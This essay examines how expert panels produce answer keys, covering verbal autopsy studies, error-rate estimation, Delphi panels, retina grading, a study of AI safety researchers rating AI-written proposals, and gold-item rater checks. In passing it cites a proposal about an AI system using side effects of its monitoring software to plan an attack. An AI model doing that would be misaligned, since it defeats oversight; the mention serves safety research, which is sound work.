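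Physicians were more often right about interviews from their own site than about those from another country. Lozano and colleagues think this is because the physicians knew which diseases were common locally. This knowledge helps on average, but it is also a likely source of shared error, since physicians who all expect malaria will tend to diagnose it in the same ambiguous fevers.

Lozano and colleagues sent a tenth of the interviews to a second physician at the same site, and to a third if the first two disagreed. They say the extra readings didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse, but they left out the figures to save space. They also argue from probability theory that a second reading can help only if a single physician is right more than half the time.

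That argument is sound for yes/no questions but not for a list of 34 causes, where two physicians who are both wrong will usually name different causes unless something leads them to the same one. Suppose three physicians are each right 45% of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other 33 causes. At least two will name the right cause for 42.5% of deaths, and at least two will name the same wrong cause for less than 3%. The remaining deaths get no label, as in this study when all three physicians differed. The panel names the right cause slightly less often than one physician would, but 94% of the labels it gives are right. The missing figures would therefore have been more useful if they had shown how often the physicians were right when they agreed.

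### How often physicians agree on the wrong cause

A later study in Delhi, *Evaluation of methods for assigning causes of death from verbal autopsies* (Benara, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), allows a rough answer. Two physicians independently read each of 2,120 interviews, and a third read the ones they disagreed on. The first two agreed on 65% of deaths, and the third agreed with one of them on another 26%. The final label matched the cause in the hospital records for 57% of deaths.

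The first two physicians agreed on 65% of deaths. Even if those included every death with a correct label, the two agreed on a wrong cause in roughly 8% of all deaths, and in more if the third reader ever led to a correct label when they disagreed. If mistakes were spread evenly over about 20 causes, two physicians who were each wrong half the time would pick the same wrong cause in only a little over 1% of deaths, so these physicians' mistakes must have clustered.

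Benara and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A family may report a fall but not have noticed the one-sided paralysis that would point to a stroke. Every physician who reads the interview then has the same misleading evidence. Physicians also named diabetes as the cause of 123 deaths, although the hospital records supported only 62. Many people with diabetes die of heart disease or stroke, and the coding rules let physicians choose which condition to name. Some of these cases reflect different standards for choosing the cause, which a clearer rule would settle.

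The hospital causes were also open to dispute. Two physicians had to agree on them from the medical records, with a third available if they disagreed, so the outcome was partly a panel label too. But that panel had laboratory tests and scans, whereas the physicians who read the interviews had at best a family's account of them.

Physicians' agreement on the cause of death varies a great deal with the list of causes. In *How Much Does a Verbal Autopsy Based Mortality Surveillance System Cost*, a study in rural India, two physicians put 94% of 1,329 deaths in the same broad chapter of the international classification of diseases. The organisers then decided that one physician per death was enough. This was a reasonable way to save money, since a second physician who nearly always agrees adds little, but the agreement was not evidence that the first physician was right.

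Others have judged improvements in the same way. *An improved method for physician-certified verbal autopsy reduces the rate of discrepancy* recommends sending disputed cases in Burkina Faso to a panel because this leaves fewer deaths without an assigned cause. Both procedures attributed about 37% of deaths to malaria.

### The dispute over the physicians' record

Researchers have argued about these results ever since, and many have a stake in the answer because they designed computer programs that compete with physicians or run surveys that depend on them.

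Peter Byass, who developed a program called InterVA, wrote in *Whither verbal autopsy?* (2011) that physicians weren't particularly good at interpreting the interviews consistently. But in *Usefulness of the Population Health Metrics Research Consortium gold standard verbal autopsy* (2014), he also found faults in the data that Lozano's team had used. Of 458 women whose deaths hospitals had attributed to pregnancy or childbirth, the families of 90 reported no pregnancy at the time of death or in the six weeks before. The families of 147 babies recorded as stillborn described a live birth. About two-thirds of all families reported breathing problems, though only 18% of the deaths had a respiratory cause. Byass suggests that relatives may have seen patients on oxygen and assumed that they couldn't breathe.

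No physician could be expected to diagnose a death in childbirth if the people interviewed reported that the woman wasn't pregnant. Part of the 2011 result therefore reflects poor evidence rather than poor judgment. This makes little practical difference to an AI developer, because a label based on misleading evidence is still wrong, and raters will still learn from it.

Murray and colleagues tested whether the interviews held more information than the physicians had used. On the same deaths, three programs reached a concordance of 49% to 54% for adults, compared with 42% for physicians. But the programs had been trained on other deaths from the same hospitals, so they could have learned quirks specific to those hospitals, including the odd interviews that Byass identified. One of the programs, Tariff, did worse than physicians in Delhi, where it matched the hospital cause for 44% of deaths,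 compared with 57% for physicians.

Prabhat Jha's group, which helps run a national survey of deaths in India, has defended physicians most persistently. Leitao, Desai and colleagues (2014) reviewed 19 studies in *Comparison of physician-certified verbal autopsy with computer-coded verbal autopsy* and found that no method was consistently best. They accept that physicians scored below 50%, but they doubt that hospital deaths are a fair test. People who die in city hospitals tend to have different illnesses from people who die in villages, and relatives who have talked to doctors describe symptoms differently.

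Jha, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated versus physician assignment of cause of death for verbal autopsies*, then ran a randomised trial on 9,374 deaths in Indian villages. They scored six programs by how closely the overall pattern of causes matched the pattern physicians had found. The average match was 62%. Two physicians had initially agreed on 83% of adult deaths, while the programs often disagreed with each other. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that neither physicians nor anything else provides a gold standard for deaths nobody attended. The trial therefore shows that physicians are more consistent than the programs, but it can't show that they are more accurate, because a program that corrected a physician's mistake would have scored lower for it. *Robust metrics for assessing the performance of different verbal autopsy cause assignment* (2011), which set out the measures used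 in this field, warned that without a rigorous standard such scores measure only similarity.

Defenders also argue that individual mistakes matter less than totals. If physicians wrongly call 20 strokes heart attacks and 20 heart attacks strokes, the national figures are still right. *Validation of physician certified verbal autopsy using conventional autopsy* (de André, Bierrenbach and colleagues, 2022) found some support for this in São Paulo, where pathologists had examined the bodies of 2,060 people. One physician read the interviews and reproduced the overall pattern of causes fairly well, but was unreliable on many individual deaths. The totals still contained large errors. The physician attributed 15.5% of deaths to stroke and 26.5% to blocked heart arteries, while the pathologists attributed 6.8% and 36.3%.

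Errors that cancel out may not matter to a developer who only wants to know what proportion of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, but they harm a rater in training, who studies the items one at a time and learns something false from each wrong label.

In the most recent defence, *Physician assignment of causes of death from verbal autopsies* (*Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, September 2026), Rao, Kalter and colleagues argue that a trained physician can sort out contradictory answers, use old prescriptions and discharge notes, and trace the chain of events that led to a death. Rao had also worked on the Delhi study. The article presents a new WHO manual with diagnostic guidelines and training exercises, and recommends that experts re-examine a sample of each programme's cases. It also calls verbal autopsy "at best an interim arrangement" until doctors can certify every death.

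The exercises and the re-examination check whether physicians are consistent and follow the guidelines. Rao and colleagues give no figures on how often physicians are right, and their proposals would not produce any. Their case is that many countries have no better source of information. Developers who use panels often have no better source either.

Physicians' labels are also used to train and test the programs. *Population cause of death estimation using verbal autopsy methods*, which reviews 20 years of trials in Ghana, reports that they are still the most common training data for the software. *Computer assisted verbal autopsy* compared language models with physicians on deaths in Sierra Leone, using only records on which two physicians had initially agreed. Agreed labels are probably more accurate than disputed ones, but the Delhi figures suggest that a fair number are wrong, and a model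 that classified those deaths correctly would have been scored as wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from the votes alone

Statisticians have tried to estimate how accurate judges are without outcomes to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed the best-known method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. A simplified case with three experts shows why it can work.

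If two experts' errors are independent, and each is equally accurate on safe and unsafe replies, the agreement formula can be rewritten as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

where a and b are their accuracies. Three experts form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. Suppose the first and second experts agree on 74% of replies, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2a − 1 for the first expert. So 2a − 1 is 0.8, and the first expert is right on 90% of replies. The same steps give 80% and 70% for the other two. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well, so someone has to assume that the experts do better than guessing.)

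Dawid and Skene's full method is iterative, handles more than two labels, and allows for experts who recognise some kinds of item better than others.

1. Start with provisional labels, such as the majority vote on each item.
2. Treat these labels as correct and estimate how often each expert mistakes one label for another.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, giving more weight to the experts who seem more reliable.
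4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The result can be better than a majority vote, because one careful expert may outweigh two careless ones. But the method assumes that, for a given true label, the experts make mistakes independently. The panel with the faulty textbook breaks this assumption. Each of its members is right on 80% of replies, and any two agree on 77.6%. From that agreement rate, the equations estimate each expert's accuracy at 87%. If half the replies are safe and the experts err equally often on safe and unsafe ones, their votes will have the same pattern as those of three independent experts who really are right 87% of the time, so no calculation on the votes can tell the two panels apart.

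Dawid and Skene's method is a form of latent class analysis, which treats the true label as a hidden category that the votes only partly reveal. Later versions allow for dependent errors, some by adding a term for each pair of experts who tend to err together, others by assuming that certain items are hard for everyone. These additions need more data than a small panel can supply. Three experts who answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. Dawid and Skene's model already uses all seven to estimate the share of "yes" items and two error rates for each expert.

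With a larger panel, the analyst can add terms for dependence between panelists' errors, but still has to choose what form that dependence takes. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that different choices can fit the votes about equally well yet lead to different estimated error rates. In 2008 they found that knowing the outcome for some of the cases makes it easier to choose between models. So a developer who can check even part of the answer key should probably do that before buying more votes.

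### What disagreement can rule out

The method in Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025) assumes that each item has one correct answer, but makes no assumptions about independence. It uses counts of the judges' answers to work out which combinations of scores are possible, without estimating how accurate the judges are.

One of the examples uses 25 comparisons of AI answers from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. For each one, two graders chose answer A, answer B or a tie. The people who built the test chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The language model GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times.

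Whatever the right answers were, GPT-4, the human graders or both must have missed at least a third of the true As, the true Bs or the true ties. If both had recognised more than two-thirds of each, there could be at most 5 true As and 4 true ties, because GPT-4 chose A only 4 times and a tie only 3 times. There could be at most 14 true Bs, because the human graders chose B only 10 times. That adds up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons.

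Corrada-Emmanuel puts the limit lower, at 46%. That seems to be a mistake, because with an answer key of 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties, both graders could recognise at least two-thirds of each kind. The reasoning also works with the higher figure, and a developer could use it to check automated judges. If the counts show that two judges can't both meet a required standard, at least one of them needs attention.

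An alarm that relies on disagreement can't detect a mistake that all the judges share. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that anyone who publishes an answer key based on experts who disagreed should also state the maximum accuracy those experts could have had. MT-Bench's human experts agreed on about 80% of comparisons, so two typical experts could average at most 90% accuracy, close to the maximum for the HealthBench physicians. This figure would be easy to add to any report on a panel and useful to include, though readers might mistake it for an estimate of the experts' actual accuracy.

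### A study that could settle the question for AI grading

Researchers could test panels of AI graders much as Lozano and colleagues tested physicians, but in fields where outcomes are easier to get. They could use AI-written code with hidden tests, mathematical proofs that a computer can check, medical questions based on patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed, and forecasts that will resolve within months.

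Several panels would label the answers without seeing the outcomes, and the researchers would keep each expert's first vote. They would then randomly assign new raters to train on panel labels, train on outcomes, or only read the guidelines. All the raters would grade the same new set of answers, and the researchers would score those grades against both the panel labels and the outcomes.

The most important number to measure would be c, the share of the panel's mistakes that raters repeat. If raters trained on panel labels were as accurate as those trained on outcomes, the panel would be a good substitute. They would be learning its mistakes if they came to agree with the panel more without becoming more accurate. A panel that is right 80% of the time makes about 100 mistakes on 500 answers, which is enough to measure c for each rater to within about ten percentage points. Comparing the experts'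 separate votes would also show how strongly their errors correlate, and so how much a larger panel would help.

Research on causes of death suggests three precautions. Researchers should fix the criteria for a correct answer in advance, as Lozano and colleagues did. They should base the correct answer on evidence that the panel didn't have. In São Paulo, the pathologists read the family's own account before naming a cause, so their verdicts weren't fully independent of the interviews. Researchers should also check answers on which the experts were unanimous, because a mistake that all the experts share produces a unanimous answer.

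Pension advice and replies to grieving users would still lack outcomes. A developer could judge how far the results apply to these tasks only by comparing the fields that were tested. If raters repeated a similar share of the panel's mistakes in code, medicine and forecasting, the developer could reasonably expect a similar share for pensions. If the share varied widely between fields, a good result in medicine would be little help to a developer whose raters grade financial advice.

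## Whether discussion among experts corrects errors or spreads them

Suppose three pharmacists grade an AI reply about a child's dose of paracetamol, and two call it safe. The third has noticed that the user gave the child's weight in pounds and the AI read it as kilograms. Once the third points this out, the other two rightly change their grades, although they were the majority. Now suppose nobody has missed anything, and the third pharmacist gives way only because the other two are senior. Both discussions end in a unanimous label, but the first made the label more accurate, while the second only hid a disagreement that the developer might have wanted to know about.

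Researchers can tell whether a discussion corrected errors or spread them by using questions with known answers and recording what each expert thought before and after. A developer who sees only the final labels doesn't have enough information to do this.

### Delphi panels with known answers

Researchers have tested the Delphi method's anonymous rounds on almanac facts and short-term forecasts. *An Evaluation of Delphi* (Woudenberg, 1991) reviewed the quantitative studies and found no evidence that the method was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments. It also concluded that panels reach consensus mainly through pressure to conform, which panelists feel when they see the summary of the group's answers, even though the answers are anonymous.

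Rowe and Wright (1999) were more positive in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi panels beat the plain average of people's separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They showed no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. Most of the experimental panels differed greatly from real ones, since students often answered general-knowledge questions and saw little more than the group's median between rounds.

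The two reviews can be reconciled. If the people who give way are mostly those furthest from the truth, conformity alone will make the average more accurate. Rowe and Wright found some support for this in an earlier experiment, in which people with more accurate first answers changed them less. People who saw others' reasons were also less inclined to change their answers than people who saw only statistics, but their changes were more often improvements. However, *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) found that a majority drew dissenters towards its answer even when that answer was wrong.

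### Who gives way

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on who revises. Suppose each panel member moves a fraction w of the way from their own answer x to the group's average. Then

change in the average = −covariance(w, x)

The average rises if people with low answers move further than people with high ones, and falls if they move less. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward the average, it doesn't change.

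For example, five experts estimate how many of 100 replies are unsafe, and the true number is 20. Experts A and B are nearly right, and the other three are far too low. In the last two columns of the table, experts who "hold firm" move 10% of the way to the average, and those who "give way" move 50%.

| Expert | First estimate | Everyone moves 30% | A and B hold firm, the rest give way | A and B give way, the rest hold firm |
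| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 17.6 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| B | 22 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 17.0 |
| C | 4 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| D | 6 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| E | 8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Average | 12.0 | 12.0 | 13.4 | 10.6 |

When every expert moves the same proportion of the way toward the average, the average is no better, but the estimates now run from 6.4 to 19 instead of from 4 to 22. The new range no longer includes the true value, and a developer who takes the narrower range as a sign of quality will be more confident for no good reason.

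In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues saw something similar in real groups. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw nothing, their group's average, or everyone's individual answers, depending on the question. Both kinds of feedback made their answers converge without reducing the group's collective error. The truth tended to end nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident.

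In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017), 1,360 online participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, then revised twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. In groups where everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate because people who were further off revised more. In groups where everyone was connected to one central person, the average moved towards that person's answer, which helped only when that answer was on the same side of the average as the true value.

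The experiments differ in size and in how they measured a group's success, so they don't contradict each other outright. Becker's centralised groups are probably the more relevant case for an answer key, because a panel with one eminent member, or with a senior expert who settles disputes, is much like them. Such a panel may do very well, but its accuracy depends heavily on that one person's.

People in these two experiments exchanged only numbers, and talking may help more. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018), 5,180 people at a live event answered general-knowledge questions, discussed some of them in groups of five, and answered again. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of people's separate answers. The groups couldn't influence one another,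 so a bad argument in one group couldn't spread to the others. Organisers of expert panels could copy this by running several small panels and comparing their labels, although three separate panels of three cost at least as much as one panel of nine.

### Three retina specialists

Medical AI researchers often cite a study of diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) in favour of discussion. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade photographs of the back of the eye on a five-point scale. The specialists first worked alone, then discussed every image they had graded differently until they agreed.

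According to this agreed grade, 210 of the 1,813 images showed moderate or worse disease. The individual specialists had detected between 74.4% and 82.1% of these, and their majority vote had detected 185 (88.1%). The vote had graded 22 of the other 25 as free of disease. Discussion changed the vote's grade on 113 images in total and made it more severe on 97 of them.

Some of these changes were very likely corrections. The specialists had mistaken dust on the camera lens for tiny bulges in blood vessels, and dust leaves the same mark on many patients' photographs, so anyone who had spotted it could show the others. They also found that some of them had been using a different rule for macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Other changes were closer to making new rules. The scale's definitions were unclear in places, for example on whether an image with numerous haemorrhages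 was moderate or severe, and the specialists agreed on finer definitions as they went. All three said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors normally do in the clinic.

The percentages can't show that discussion made the grades more accurate, because the same three people supplied both the first grades and the standard. Krause and colleagues write that detecting the remaining 11.9% of cases required discussion, which assumes that the discussed grade was right. If a forceful specialist had wrongly persuaded the other two that some images showed disease, the researchers would have counted those images as cases that the vote had missed.

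Specialist C had the highest sensitivity, and C's initial grades were also closest to the final grades, with a weighted kappa of 0.91 compared with 0.82 and 0.80 for the others. C may have been the best at reading the images or the best at persuading colleagues, and the figures would look the same either way.

The specialists didn't discuss images on which all three had agreed, so discussion couldn't correct a mistake they shared. Suppose all of them had overlooked moderate disease in another 20 images, and the agreed grades were otherwise right. The vote would really have detected 185 of 230 diseased images (80%) and the grade reached by discussion 210 of 230 (91%), but the study would have reported the same results.

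Krause's team also had three ophthalmologists grade the images separately. Their majority vote detected 83.8% of the cases identified by the specialists' agreed grades. It would have been useful to know whether the specialists' grades were closer to the ophthalmologists' after the discussion than before it. That would have been some evidence that the specialists had moved towards something other people could see too.

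### Eye grades checked against scans

Macular edema is a harder test because doctors properly diagnose it with optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Krause's specialists had only flat photographs, so they looked for hard exudates, fatty deposits that often accompany the swelling. Krause and colleagues list this as a key limitation.

*Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs using deep learning* (Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues, 2020) later compared specialists' readings of photographs with scans of the same eyes. The specialists detected 82% to 85% of the eyes with swelling at the centre of the retina, but correctly cleared only 45% to 50% of the eyes without it. An AI model trained on the scan results detected the swelling about as well and correctly cleared 80% of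 the eyes without it.

The researchers scored specialists who read alone, so their result doesn't directly test discussion, but it does suggest an error that discussion would have struggled to fix. Krause's specialists had spent some of their time agreeing how close to the centre of the retina a deposit had to lie. That made their grades consistent, but they needed the scans to learn how often the swelling was really there.

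### Pairs of AI safety researchers

AI developers now face the same problem with a task that has no equivalent of a scan. Some hope to have AI systems do safety research, and such a system has to judge which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this skill. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 short research proposals, three for each of 45 prompts, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated them. A proposal might test whether an AI system can use side effects of the software that monitors it to plan an attack.

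Four researchers rated the proposals for each prompt.

1. Each researcher scored the three proposals alone, from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and recorded weak, medium or strong confidence.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher then revised their own scores privately, with no obligation to agree with their partner.

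The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal, six for the first scores and four for the discussion. The study then measured how often a person's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair. This is a much better check than whether partners agreed with each other, because two people who had merely persuaded each other would have no particular reason to end up closer to two others who weren't in the conversation.

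Baig and colleagues report that agreement with the other pair rose from 53%, barely better than chance, to 68%. That increase combines the effects of discussion and of keeping only strong-confidence judgments. The table separates the two effects for proposals written for the same prompt, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Judgments compared | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
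| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |
| Weak confidence | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium confidence | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong confidence | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| Strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 46% (26) | 83% (18) |

Across all judgments, discussion didn't raise agreement with outsiders. Agreement rose only among judgments that researchers held with strong confidence. Discussion may have helped mostly by teaching researchers which of their opinions to trust, so that they stopped rating shaky judgments as "strong" and started rating sound ones that way. That would still be useful to a developer, who could keep only the strong judgments.

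The gain from 59% to 68% is also uncertain. Each figure is based on 58 to 70 comparisons, so chance alone will typically move it by about six points. Seven researchers still had strong-confidence judgments after discussion. All seven agreed with outsiders more on those judgments than on their first judgments overall, but the one who supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons improved by only two points. There is some evidence that discussion added information, because when Baig and colleagues simply averaged partners' first scores, agreement was 57%, no better than before.

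The researchers used an AI model, Claude Fable 5, to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
| --- | --- |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One person misread the proposal | 17% |
| One person didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
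| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer its prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a quarter of the disagreements come from misreading a proposal or not knowing about earlier work, and a partner can correct either by pointing to a sentence or a paper. When researchers expect different results, only an experiment can show who is right. When they weigh a proposal's qualities differently, there may be no right answer, as with the psychiatrists' views on disclaimers. In one recorded case, a researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step, while the partner thought it lacked novelty. After talking, they understood each other but kept their rankings.

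### From 68% to 77%

To turn these ratings into a test, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different prompts. They kept the 166 pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. A few proposals appeared in dozens of these pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten, which left 92 pairs.

The label on each pair of proposals is a single researcher's preference. One person supplied 38 of the 92 labels, the top three supplied 79 between them, and four of the ten supplied none. Scores from the other discussion pair matched the labels on 77% of the 85 proposal pairs that could be compared. For many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the team combined scores from different people. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both.

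The 77% figure is less reliable than it looks. Dropping surplus pairs at random would have given anywhere from 70% to 82%, and excluding the four most common proposals lowers the figure to about 70%. The team also chose its filters partly by checking which ones raised agreement on these same ratings, which usually inflates the result.

Nobody has carried out the proposals, so nobody knows which would have produced better research. All ten researchers came through two organisations in the same small field and probably share some of its fashions. Their instructions also asked for preferences that "an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with". Partners conforming to each other would not easily explain agreement between separate pairs. That agreement is evidence that the researchers had a common standard, but it is only weak evidence that the standard picks out good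 research.

### How AI models scored

Baig and colleagues asked 19 AI models to predict the labels. Claude Fable 5 did best at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, three versions of GPT-5.6 scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best of them would have reached 60% about half the time.

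Fable 5 probably wasn't just lucky, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as the researchers let it reason for longer. When it could see the prompts, it scored 69% on pairs from different prompts but only 31% on the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. The models gave a lot of weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, even though the researchers had told both raters and models to ignore this. When the researchers hid the prompt, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the shared-prompt pairs, because much of their trouble with those pairs had come from applying a different standard than the one they were given.

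Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this test. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, apparently because it did well on pairs that contained the few most common proposals. A score based on agreement doesn't show whether a low-scoring model lacks research judgment, follows the wrong standard, or disagrees with the researchers for good reasons.

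The comparison with people also needs care because the 77% comes from researchers who had talked to a partner and revised their scores, while the models worked alone. Before discussion, researchers' strong-confidence preferences between proposals from different prompts matched outsiders' scores 59% of the time when the gap was at least two points. That is about the same as Fable 5's result, though on a different set of pairs.

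AI judgment can look very different when it is measured by experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them choose experiments, which a separate AI agent ran. A model scored well if its experiments solved the problem with little computing power. On eight tasks, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

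This shows that parts of "research taste" can be tested against outcomes. It doesn't show that the safety researchers' labels were wrong, because designing experiments for a set problem is a different skill from choosing which problem deserves four months' work. Carrying out both proposals in ten of the TASTE pairs would take 20 projects, each planned for two people over four months, or more than 13 years of work for one person. AI agents could perhaps run reduced versions much more cheaply, and even a few results would show whether the researchers' strong preferences predict outcomes.

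### What a filter for agreement removes

When discussion fails to produce agreement, developers often drop the item. A medical school in Indonesia dropped many items this way when it built a test of professional behaviour for applicants. A typical scenario in *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* (Soemantri, Findyartini and colleagues, 2022) describes a student from a remote island who never speaks in group work because he has no laptop. Applicants rate responses such as lending him a laptop, telling the teacher, or leaving him to find his own solution, on a scale from very appropriate to very inappropriate.

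The school first asked 102 experts and 20 students to answer the questions. It kept a response only if at least 70% of them put it on the same side of the scale, as appropriate or inappropriate. It kept 412 responses and removed the other 176, or 30% of the total. If all 122 people answered, a response needed at least 86 votes on one side to be kept and be given a correct answer.

The vote count doesn't show why experts disagreed about each removed response. Some responses were probably badly worded. Others may have described real dilemmas on which thoughtful doctors differ, and those might be the most interesting ones for an exam about professional behaviour. On a few, a well-informed minority may have been right.

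The school then tested the remaining questions on 431 students and dropped another 92 responses because students' marks on them correlated poorly with their marks on the whole test. This second filter can detect a wrong answer in the key. If the panel was mistaken and the strongest students knew better, those students would lose marks while weaker students gained them, making the correlation low or negative. But the filter removes the question without correcting the key, and it misses the error if the students share the panel's mistake.

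In a made-up example, three experts judge 100 AI replies as safe or unsafe, and a developer keeps only the replies with unanimous labels as practice items. Each expert is right 95% of the time on 60 easy replies, 60% of the time on 30 hard ones, and only 10% of the time on the last 10, which involve a common misconception. Within each group, the experts' errors are independent.

| Kind of reply | Before filtering | Kept as unanimous | Kept with the wrong label |
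| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 60 | 51.4 | 0.0 |
| Hard | 30 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| Common misconception | 10 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Total | 100 | 67.1 | 9.2 |

Keeping only the unanimous labels raises accuracy to 86%, from 79% for a majority vote on all 100 replies. But it removes nearly three-quarters of the hard replies and only about a quarter of the misconceptions, and the misconceptions now account for most of the wrong labels. Raters who train on this set will get little practice with difficult judgments.

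Baig and colleagues filtered on confidence and score gaps instead of unanimity, and they kept 16 pairs on which most of the outside scores contradicted the label. But they still used agreement to judge data quality. They excluded ratings for another 24 prompts, collected by a slightly different process, because agreement was much lower and they took this as a sign of lower quality. They may well be right, since only four of the ten researchers took part, but those proposals may also have been harder to judge.

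A developer who needs a clean certification test can use only the items experts agree on and keep the rejected items in a separate file, with each expert's first answer and reasons. Someone can then rewrite the confusing items and set a policy for those where experts weigh things differently. When there is money to check outcomes, the items on which experts expect different results should be checked first, because at least one expert is wrong and the check would show who.

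## What happens to a rater who is right when the panel is wrong

If a mistake gets past the panel's discussions and filters, it ends up in the answer key, and a rater who knows better will eventually encounter it. Suppose a user who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks a chatbot how to eat less salt, and the chatbot suggests a salt substitute. The panel labels this reply safe. A trainee labels it unsafe, because many salt substitutes contain a lot of potassium, and lisinopril can already raise potassium to dangerous levels. The trainee's label is a correct minority judgment, one that matches the outcome but not the panel label.

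The trainer marks the answer wrong and passes on the panel's explanation that people with high blood pressure benefit from eating less sodium. That is true, so it sounds convincing. The trainee may conclude that the risk was imaginary and label similar replies safe from then on. They may privately disagree but give the panel's answer. Or they may keep labelling such replies unsafe and lose their place in the programme.

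The developer knows which raters it removed, but it can't tell persuaded raters from silently compliant ones because both give the same labels. The difference matters because a compliant rater still knows about the potassium and could tell anyone who asked.

### Persuasion or compliance

Solomon Asch described both reactions in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). In his experiments, college students compared the lengths of lines after hearing a group of his helpers all give the same wrong answer. People who did the task alone were wrong less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students who heard the group gave its wrong answer 36.8% of the time. Some who gave in told Asch they had decided the group must be right, and others said they hadn't wanted to spoil his results. Trainee raters see a label and an explanation instead of a roomful of people, but their questions are much harder than comparing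 lines, so they have better reason to doubt themselves.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether panel feedback teaches raters to predict the panel instead of judging the work, but there is some indirect evidence. Several forecasters in Karger's COVID-19 study admitted to reporting numbers they didn't believe. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, recounts a similar suspicion that Bernardin and Buckley had about the older courses that warned raters against leniency and halo. They thought trainees might be giving the ratings they believed the experimenters expected, since the ratings changed in the intended direction without becoming more accurate.

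A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether training persuades raters of the panel's errors or only makes them comply. Researchers could plant known errors in an answer key, train raters on it, and then pay half the raters for matching the panel and half for matching the outcome. If the second group repeated fewer of the planted errors, some raters had only been complying. If both groups repeated them equally often, the training had probably persuaded them.

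### How a perfect rater fails the test

Suppose a panel is wrong on 15% of items and a rater is right on all of them. The programme hides 20 randomly chosen gold items in the rater's work and requires 80% agreement, so the rater can miss four. The chance that exactly j of the 20 gold items have a wrong label is

C(20, j) × 0.15^j × 0.85^(20 − j)

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from 20. The chances for zero to four wrong labels add up to 83%. The other 17% of the time, the key contains at least five mistakes and the perfect rater fails.

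Most programmes keep testing their raters. If each round uses fresh gold items, a rater with an 83% chance of passing one round has about a 47% chance of passing four in a row (0.83^4).

| Share of panel labels that are wrong | Perfect rater fails one round | Perfect rater fails at least one of four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10% | 4% | 16% |
| 15% | 17% | 53% |
| 20% | 37% | 84% |

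A rater who copies the panel passes every round but is right on only 85% of items. If a developer starts with 100 perfect raters and 100 copiers and removes anyone who fails a round, about 47 perfect raters and all 100 copiers remain after four rounds. The pool's average accuracy falls from 92.5% to about 90%.

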